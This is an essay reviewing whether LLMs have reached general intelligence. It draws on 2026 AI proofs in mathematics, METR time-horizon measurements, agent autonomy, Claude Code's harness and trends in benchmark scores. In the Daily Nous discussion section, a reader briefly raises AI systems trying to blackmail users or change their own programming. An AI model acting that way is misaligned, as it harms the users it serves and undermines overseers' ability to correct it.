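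Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems but reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove outright. If the proof contains a major new idea, those statements and the code behind them are a sensible place to look for it.

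### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

A four-dimensional sphere is the set of all points at a fixed distance from a center in five-dimensional space. Topologists count two spaces as the same if they can stretch and bend one into the other without tearing or gluing. Two spaces are *smoothly* the same only if the match between them also preserves smooth curves and everything else that calculus needs. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is smoothly the same as that sphere.

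*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) summarizes the history. Stephen Smale settled the topological Poincaré conjecture for five or more dimensions in 1961, Michael Freedman for four in 1982 and Grigori Perelman for three in 2002–03. The smooth version in four dimensions remained open until 4 December 2026, when OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved it. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one topologically but not smoothly. The papers list only "OpenAI" as author, so it is unclear how much the company's mathematicians contributed.

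The model found two ways to disprove the conjecture. One uses monopoles, a tool that mathematicians borrowed from physics, and has a proof in Lean. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one exotic sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spheres.

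The other route uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined in earlier papers. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the proof followed a research program Morrison had helped develop. This route has no Lean proof yet, and Morrison has invited other mathematicians and their AIs to help write one.

### Were the problems obscure?

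The rebuttal was right about this in February. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point: "Problem obscurity is not difficulty." It also found that, at the end of June, Tao's public record of AI work on Erdős problems still listed fewer cases of AI working alone than of literature search, human–AI collaboration or translating proofs into Lean.

The obscurity of the problems can't explain the later proofs. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics and carried a million-dollar prize. When Alpöge made his announcement, Alessandro Masullo already had a 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI. According to Williams, Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

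Developers can also make AI look stronger than it is by trying many famous problems and announcing only the ones that turn out to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thinks it was reasonable to suspect this of earlier proofs but not of the Riemann hypothesis proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other challenge as a warning sign of dangerous AI.

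A famous problem needn't be a deep one, however. GPT-6 Astra proved the well-known Erdős–Sós conjecture with a counting argument, according to *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026). Many able people had apparently missed this approach, which was fairly simple by research standards. The Riemann proof doesn't look that simple, even if much of its length turns out to be unnecessary. So the later proofs overturn the claim about obscurity.

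### Can anyone tell recombination from invention?

The claim about recombination is harder to test, because recombining existing ideas can be a form of invention. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis probably required either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked. Such a connection would be a recombination, and mathematicians have long valued these connections highly.

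Human proofs depend on earlier work too. Perelman solved the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by completing a program that Richard Hamilton had begun, and nobody concludes that he only recombined techniques. OpenAI's model likewise followed the program that Morrison had helped to develop. In the Riemann case, Alpöge was partly responsible for the step that sounds most like recombination, which was finding a setting where two ideas might work together.

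At the lowest level, every proof is a recombination. Rubinstein checked the Riemann proof and found that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean builds all its proofs from the same few rules. The rebuttal's claim about recombination means little until someone specifies how large the recombined pieces are. Combining 50 years of number theory to settle a question from 1859 is not routine in the way that rearranging a few textbook tricks is, even if each piece already existed.

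Calling the process "search" also doesn't make it shallow. Persiflage borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, and writes that Alpöge found one with a proof in it and took it off the shelf. (Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive.) But finding the right book is the hard part. If a proof has 100 steps, with 20 plausible moves at each, there are about 10^130 possible sequences, far more than any computer could try. A system that finds the proof must have some way of telling which moves are promising, and that ability is much of what people mean by insight in a person.

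Still, some evidence would make invention more or less likely:

- **What remains after removing known results.** Rubinstein's draft lists the published results that the Riemann proof uses. If specialists can trace every important step to one of them, the proof is a recombination, though a remarkable one. If they find a concept or a lemma with no precedent, the rebuttal's claim is wrong for this case.
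- **Whether experts had expected the route.** On Erdős problem #1196, people who had tried it reportedly began by translating it into the language of probability. GPT solved it in its original terms, and Tao told Nature that the solution implicitly linked whole numbers with probability. Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions. By contrast, Tao wrote that a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster produced with AI in November, follows one of the paths that experts had expected.
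- **Whether others can use the idea.** *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* extends Astra's counting argument to a more general conjecture. Its authors adapted the argument themselves without using AI, so it contained something that people could understand and build on.
- **What experts think when they don't know the author.** Judges could grade AI and human proofs for novelty without knowing which was which. This would guard against both excitement about AI and prejudice against it, though the proofs would have to be in a form that people can read.

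The claim that AI mainly recombines existing techniques is still accurate on present evidence. It fits the Poincaré proof well and may fit the Riemann proof too. But it is no longer a reason to dismiss the proofs, because recombination on this scale has solved problems that the best mathematicians could not.

Solving problems is also only part of mathematics, and the proofs are much weaker evidence that AI can recognize which questions are worth asking than that it can answer them. People posed every problem in the table, and they valued many mainly for the theory a solution would require. Shortly before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated answer could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

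### Does mathematical ability carry over?

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue could only play chess, so an exact comparison would support the rebuttal. But the AI models behind the recent proofs are not specialists of that kind. AI has now solved major problems about primes, fluids, networks, quantum computers and four-dimensional spaces, and Astra, which proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, also writes programs and holds conversations.

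Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a program like Lean can reject a bad proof with certainty and little computation. A model can therefore fail thousands of times, both in training and while working on a problem. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That covers much of programming and some of science, but leaves out much of ordinary life. Williams suggests that AI may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check in advance whether two relatives will quarrel if they sit together.

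The claim that success in mathematics doesn't establish ability in other domains still holds after all the proofs of 2026, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in AI systems.

This limits how much the proofs support Chen and colleagues' argument. The Riemann proof arguably reaches their superhuman tier, but it shows deeper ability in mathematics, where their evidence was already strongest.

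## Can current systems carry out long tasks without human help?

People chose the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 and choose most of its other work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat this dependence on people as a central weakness. They write that LLMs lack persistent goals, "struggle with long-horizon reasoning", and need people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs do not "initiate action unprompted", but deny that intelligence requires this ability.

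Choosing a goal and carrying out a long task are separate abilities. A builder who never starts work without an order may still be able to put up a whole house alone. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses separate scales for an agent's autonomy and its *horizon*, the length of the series of actions it must sustain to reach a goal.

### Does general intelligence need goals of its own?

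Chen and colleagues give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which only answers questions. According to Will Conner's summary in the discussion at Daily Nous, they also argue that people easily confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

Conner finds this far too quick. He considers the view that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue those goals adaptively. If that is right, he says, LLMs are not generally intelligent and never could be. Conner stresses that he is no expert and doesn't insist that the view is true, but he complains that some experts hold it and the essay gives no argument against it. The Oracle example is not such an argument, since anyone who accepts the requirement will say that the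 Oracle is not *generally* intelligent.

Conner's requirement covers both setting new goals that serve an existing one and changing the existing goal itself. Suppose a woman's train is canceled on the way to a job interview. She might decide, without being told, to find a bus and phone ahead, which would serve her goal of getting the job. She might also decide that she no longer wants the job. Coding agents already set new goals of the first kind, for example when they install a missing piece of software that stopped their program, then continue. There is much less evidence that they do the second. Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition requires only the first.

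An engineer can also turn an oracle into an agent with a short program. The program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, gives the model the result and repeats. Coding agents work roughly this way. So even if Conner is right about a model that only answers questions, it doesn't follow that his "never" applies to the same model in such a loop.

The essay's concession is also slightly out of date. *The Agent Board* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents, cites two products from August and September 2026, xAI's Grok Bot and OpenAI's "dots", which their makers or the press describe as persistent or always on. An agent that checks a mailbox every hour no longer waits for a prompt, but its purpose, like an alarm clock's, still comes from the person who set it.

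One reader at Daily Nous asked whether AI systems had already shown agency by trying to blackmail users or change their own programming. Another replied that a chatbot in such a story has only produced text of a familiar kind. That reply works for a chatbot that declares its love, but less well for an agent, whose text may be a command that deletes a file.

### Why long tasks are hard

A task counts as long here if its later steps depend on earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. The only two that changed anything outside the agent were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

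Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that makes the right move 99% of the time, and can't recover from a wrong one, will finish a 69-step task about half the time. To do equally well over 690 steps, it would have to be right 99.9% of the time. Real agents often notice and repair mistakes, though repairs take time. Repeated failures can turn a 20-step task into an 80-step one, so the number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of what it can do.

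METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

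p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds.
- t is the time a person needs for the task.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The table shows what this gives for a horizon of five hours, with b set to 1 to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
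|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 33 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 15 minutes | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 33% |
| 20 hours | 20% |

An agent with a five-hour horizon is therefore reliable only on much shorter tasks. The real curves are similar. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that horizons at 80% success are several times shorter than those at 50%.

A five-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success can also differ between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

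The humans in METR's comparison are also at a disadvantage, because they are competent but new to the project, and someone who knew the code would often be faster. On the other hand, METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times are off by as much as different people's times differ from one another. The horizons' growth rate hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

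### From five hours to a working week

When Nature published the essay on 2 February, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 4 hours 50 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5 (discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, three days after the longer version of the rebuttal appeared. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

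Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published by METR on 20 November, is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows from five hours to forty in eleven months, which is close to what happened. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would pass about 40.

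Growth in time horizons can exaggerate growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models needed little improvement to pass through that range. A rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger gain in ability than one from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold. This makes some of the progress before 2026 less impressive, but not the progress since, which was all above that range.

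In February, it was fair to say that AI systems "struggle with long-horizon reasoning" compared with people, who carry out projects that last for months. By November, that description no longer fit the kind of task METR started with, which has complete instructions and an answer that a program can check.

### Work inside the AI companies

Most jobs don't come with complete instructions. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program scored it.

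AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better.

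On these numbers, the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI is at most a few hours, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a still larger gap at 80% success. His figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with horizons that others estimated from scores on a different index, not with METR's measurements, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

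Weak models don't explain all of the gap. METR leaves out tasks without clear success criteria, whereas a researcher may delegate something that turns out to be impossible. OpenAI's figures also have no human baseline. A new employee who got the same short instructions and couldn't ask questions for four hours would surely fail at some of these tasks too. Normally, though, the employee would ask, and knowing when to ask is part of doing a long task well.

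Results also vary widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure.

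In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The rebuttal might count the engineer as human help, but Claude may have been able to finish and stopped because the company wants a person to approve such changes. Needing a signature for a prescription does not make a junior doctor less intelligent. To learn whether a system needs supervision, someone has to compare its results with and without a supervisor.

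### Who decides what is worth doing?

Agents still do worst when success is hard to define. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also says that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

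Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers then published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

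Both experiments treat human choices as correct, so an agent with a better idea than anyone had in 2026 would do badly on IdeaTaste. Still, nothing suggests that the agents lost points because their ideas were too original.

The results are very different once someone has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they tested only the last two. Each of their eight tasks is a new, open-ended problem of the kind AI researchers work on. The model decides on an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, a chip for AI work, or 120 hours have passed.

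The coding agent stays the same for every model tested. Otherwise, a model with mediocre ideas could win by writing faster or cleaner programs.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They measured efficiency by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. If an expert needed 23 chip-hours to reach some score, Opus 5.5 would need about 10. Its runs cost roughly a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

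With only eight tasks, the estimate is rough, but the 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 is entirely above 1. The best of about three people is also not the best in the world. But the essay's standard is an individual human, and by that standard this is a strong result on work that requires planning, remembering earlier experiments and being willing to drop a theory that isn't working. It is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason over long tasks.

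This does not address the rebuttal's claim about who formulates the task. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers discussed some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

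Agents also manage their time oddly. *AgentTime* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to work on a task for a set period. GPT-6 Astra stopped on time in 63% of its runs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. In some of the runs that stopped on time, Astra seems to have finished early and then waited until the time was up. When the requested time was about sixteen times as long, scores improved on only about a quarter of the tasks. A person with extra time would usually check the work again or find something to improve.

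### The search for a CRISPR-like system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system similar to CRISPR. CRISPR is a defense that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

The agents worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work, but that does not make their search a ten-year task by METR's definition. METR does not count a search for rare items in a large collection as a long task, because many workers can each search a part without knowing what the others found. The scale of the search is impressive, but it may not have required any agent to follow a plan for long.

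It is harder to determine how much people contributed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Claude's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic's account suggested.

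The match has at least three possible explanations. Both groups may have noticed the same thing in the same public databases. People at Anthropic who knew the field may have pointed the agents to a promising area, as Mestre suspects. Or the Copenhagen team's conversations may have reached the model or the staff. Anthropic denied the third, telling The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

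Even a complete record of the 21 hours might not show how much of the discovery depended on human help, because people can contribute before and after a search. Someone decided to look for relatives of CRISPR, and someone may have told the agents which features to look for. Someone may also have picked the good candidate out of hundreds, or run the search several times and reported only the successful attempt. Each of these steps is small, but together they could account for most of the discovery or very little of it. Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing the instructions, the rejected candidates and the number of earlier attempts.

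### Marcus on Claude Code

Much of the scaffolding around a model is software, although the rebuttal refers to "human scaffolding". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines a Claude model with a large program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and controls what happens next. In April 2026, after the program's source code leaked, Marcus called Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the LLM, in an article titled *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*.

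Marcus's reason is that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM". He describes the 3,167-line file at its center as largely one big set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. Such rules always do the same thing with the same input, while an LLM may not. He compares them to *symbolic AI*, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. Marcus has argued since 2001 that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an approach called *neurosymbolic* AI, and he regards Claude Code as a "massive vindication". In a post that traeai reproduces, he counts 53 symbolic tools and half a million lines of symbolic code, and calls the system "still not AGI".

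*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, supports his general point that the software matters. It concludes that this software, also called a *harness*, is often what limits how long a task an agent can finish. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

The rules Marcus describes may not be symbolic AI in any interesting sense. Every large program contains if-then rules, including those that run elevators and payrolls. Early AI researchers intended the rules in their systems to do the reasoning. In Claude Code, the rules mostly seem to determine which tool to run and what to show the model, while the model works out how to fix a bug. A commenter on Marcus's post recalled that developers had surrounded GPT-3 with simple rules for catching forbidden words. If so, rules around a model are not new and can't by themselves explain why coding agents improved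 so much.

Experiments that change either the model or the harness while holding the other fixed are more informative. TasteVal tested 20 models with the same coding agent, and their scores still differed enormously. In the AgentTime experiment, the gap between Astra and Fable remained when the researchers swapped the harnesses. The models account for the differences in both cases. There is good evidence that both the model and the harness matter, but not for Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic rather than because the models have improved.

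### Is it the model or the whole system that counts?

Marcus's view of Claude Code may seem to contradict the rebuttal he signed two months earlier, which counts dependence on scaffolding against LLMs. According to traeai, he says he doesn't see the companies' use of harnesses as a failure. The two positions are compatible if relying on a person to correct the model's work differs from relying on a program to test it, since the program can run with nobody there.

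Researchers always use additional software, called a scaffold, when they measure a model's performance on long tasks. METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a set of practice tasks and adjusts it to remove trivial failures. Its time horizons therefore measure the model and scaffold together, although the charts name only the model.

People also use aids. An accountant without a spreadsheet, or a historian without notes, would have a much shorter time horizon. In the Daily Nous discussion, Tim Maudlin thinks it is relevant whether a person produced an answer without a cellphone. That is relevant for an exam, but hardly anyone would ask an accountant to do a week's work without a spreadsheet.

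A reasonable rule is to count as part of the system whatever was in place before anyone knew the task, and to exclude whatever people added for that task. By this rule, Claude Code's tools are part of the system, because people use the same program to build websites and repair databases. A harness that engineers adjusted after studying a particular test is only partly included, because the adjustments contain some of the engineers' own understanding of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a better measure of its flexibility than its perfect score on the adapted setup. A person who reads the agent's draft and sends it back with corrections is not part of the system.

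The rule creates a problem for each side. Chen and colleagues make their claim about LLMs. To rely on agents that do a week's programming, they have to extend it to larger systems that contain LLMs, and the Oracle is no longer a good comparison for those. Marcus and his co-authors can't dismiss such a system as mere "statistical approximation" if half a million lines of it are symbolic code. But Marcus has other reasons to deny that it is AGI. In an interview summarized in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says that AI still needs better models of the world, better reasoning about time and space, and a way to build structured knowledge from raw data, and he expects these to take at least ten years.

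## Are the gains from one model to the next getting smaller?

Marcus's estimate of at least ten years would be more plausible if each new model improved less on the one before. Chen and colleagues' claim doesn't depend on the pace of progress, since models that had reached the human level by February 2026 would remain at that level even if progress then stopped. The rebuttal depends on it more, because if the remaining gaps are closing fast, its answer of "not yet" will soon be out of date.

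Six months before the rebuttal, Marcus told Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for The New Yorker, that he didn't hear many companies say 2025's models were a lot more useful to them than 2024's, although the newer ones did better on benchmarks. The article appeared on 12 August 2025, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Newport repeats the remark in a blog post, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

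The remark mixes up how fast scores rise, whether users notice a difference, and whether people get better work out of the models. A model can improve in one of these ways and not in the others.

### The launch of GPT-5

Sam Altman introduced GPT-5 as something like an expert with a PhD in any subject. Two days later, Marcus (2025) called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5*. He reported that it still broke the rules of chess and made mistakes about the parts of objects in pictures. On a betting site, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Thousands of users signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o.

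Marcus's main complaint was that GPT-5 was only an incremental advance, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a radical one. He thought GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-5 scores 150.0, compared with 146.9 for Grok 4 and 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025. But GPT-4 scores 126.2, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was almost 24 points, while the step from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 13. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so anyone who had used them all had already seen most of the improvement.

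### Pretraining and post-training

Newport attributes the disappointment to a change in how companies improve their models. *Pretraining* is the first stage, in which the network learns to predict text, and *post-training* is everything developers do to it afterward. Much of post-training is now *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

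According to Newport, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were so much better than their predecessors because OpenAI had pretrained bigger networks on more text. Sometime after GPT-4, companies found that further increases brought smaller gains, and from the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. In his view, post-training improves particular skills but doesn't produce the leaps people had come to expect.

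OpenAI's own figures support the first part of this account. In November 2026 its chief scientist reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well its models predict text before any post-training (Pachocki, 2026). The measure, called *pretraining loss* or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Pretraining works to lower this loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured it on computer code kept out of the training data.

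*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to 13 of these models. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since e^0.022 is about 1.02, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year. From February 2026, the loss fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, so that probability rose at a rate of about 17% a year.

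Newport was therefore probably right about pretraining at OpenAI, but the slow period ended a few months after he wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, except for the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

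The chart has weaknesses. OpenAI used only a small amount of code for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also began cutting text into longer pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some progress in the slow years.

### How much can post-training add?

Newport's car comparison understates how important post-training was. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December with data on Claude models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

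Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models had almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 |

The same is true of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 before post-training, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's index to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But Epoch AI, which uses a similar scale, also puts o3 well ahead, at 147.1 to 137.6.

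Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways to harness it. These scores are compatible with his view if a well-pretrained network contains a good deal of ability that its developers have not yet learned to draw out. In that case, progress could continue for several years while pretraining stalled. When the stall ended, the effect was again smaller than the loss figures might suggest. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much in 2026 as the improvement in OpenAI's loss did, and that researchers disagree on why.

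### Scores on successive models

An index has to compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Epoch AI's index for mathematics shows one way to do it. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a correct answer. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on its general index.

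The table gives some of the models that set a record on the general index when they came out.

| Model | Released | Score | Gain on the row above | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 15 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 5.1 | 4 months |
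| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 7.4 | 6 months |

On this evidence, scores have risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the record has gone up by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The average gain from one record to the next has also grown, from about 1.3 points among models without reasoning (GPT-4 to GPT-4.5) to about 2.2 points among reasoning models (o1-mini to Claude Fable 5).

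GPT-5 was close to the trend. Epoch AI has compared the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to an average year's progress, and the two models were released only about five months apart. But GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and better models were already available when GPT-5 came out.

In Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-August 2026, no model beat the score Claude Fable 5 set in June. The trend would have put the record about two points higher by August. A gap of that size is within the normal scatter around the trend, and stronger models followed in the autumn.

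Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from specialists in many fields, covers some of the same period. The best score was 8% in the benchmark's own paper in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. Part of this ninefold rise is misleading. The exam's makers had removed questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Tools also make the exam easier, because a model can use them to run calculations and may be able to look things up. Neither point comes close to explaining the whole increase. A model might also have learned some of the answers from online discussions of the questions.

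### Where scores did not speed up

The faster progress may be limited to certain skills. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures. Progress had sped up by a factor of two or three on the general index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

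Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which progress sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best there because developers can reward millions of correct attempts without paying people to grade them. Progress may have been slower on tasks that are harder to check, which is what Newport's account predicts. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

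The speed-up may also have been a one-time event for each company. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. If both speed-ups came from working out how to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, they are no reason to expect another. They don't point to a slowdown either, since each company's models kept improving at the new rate.

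### What users notice

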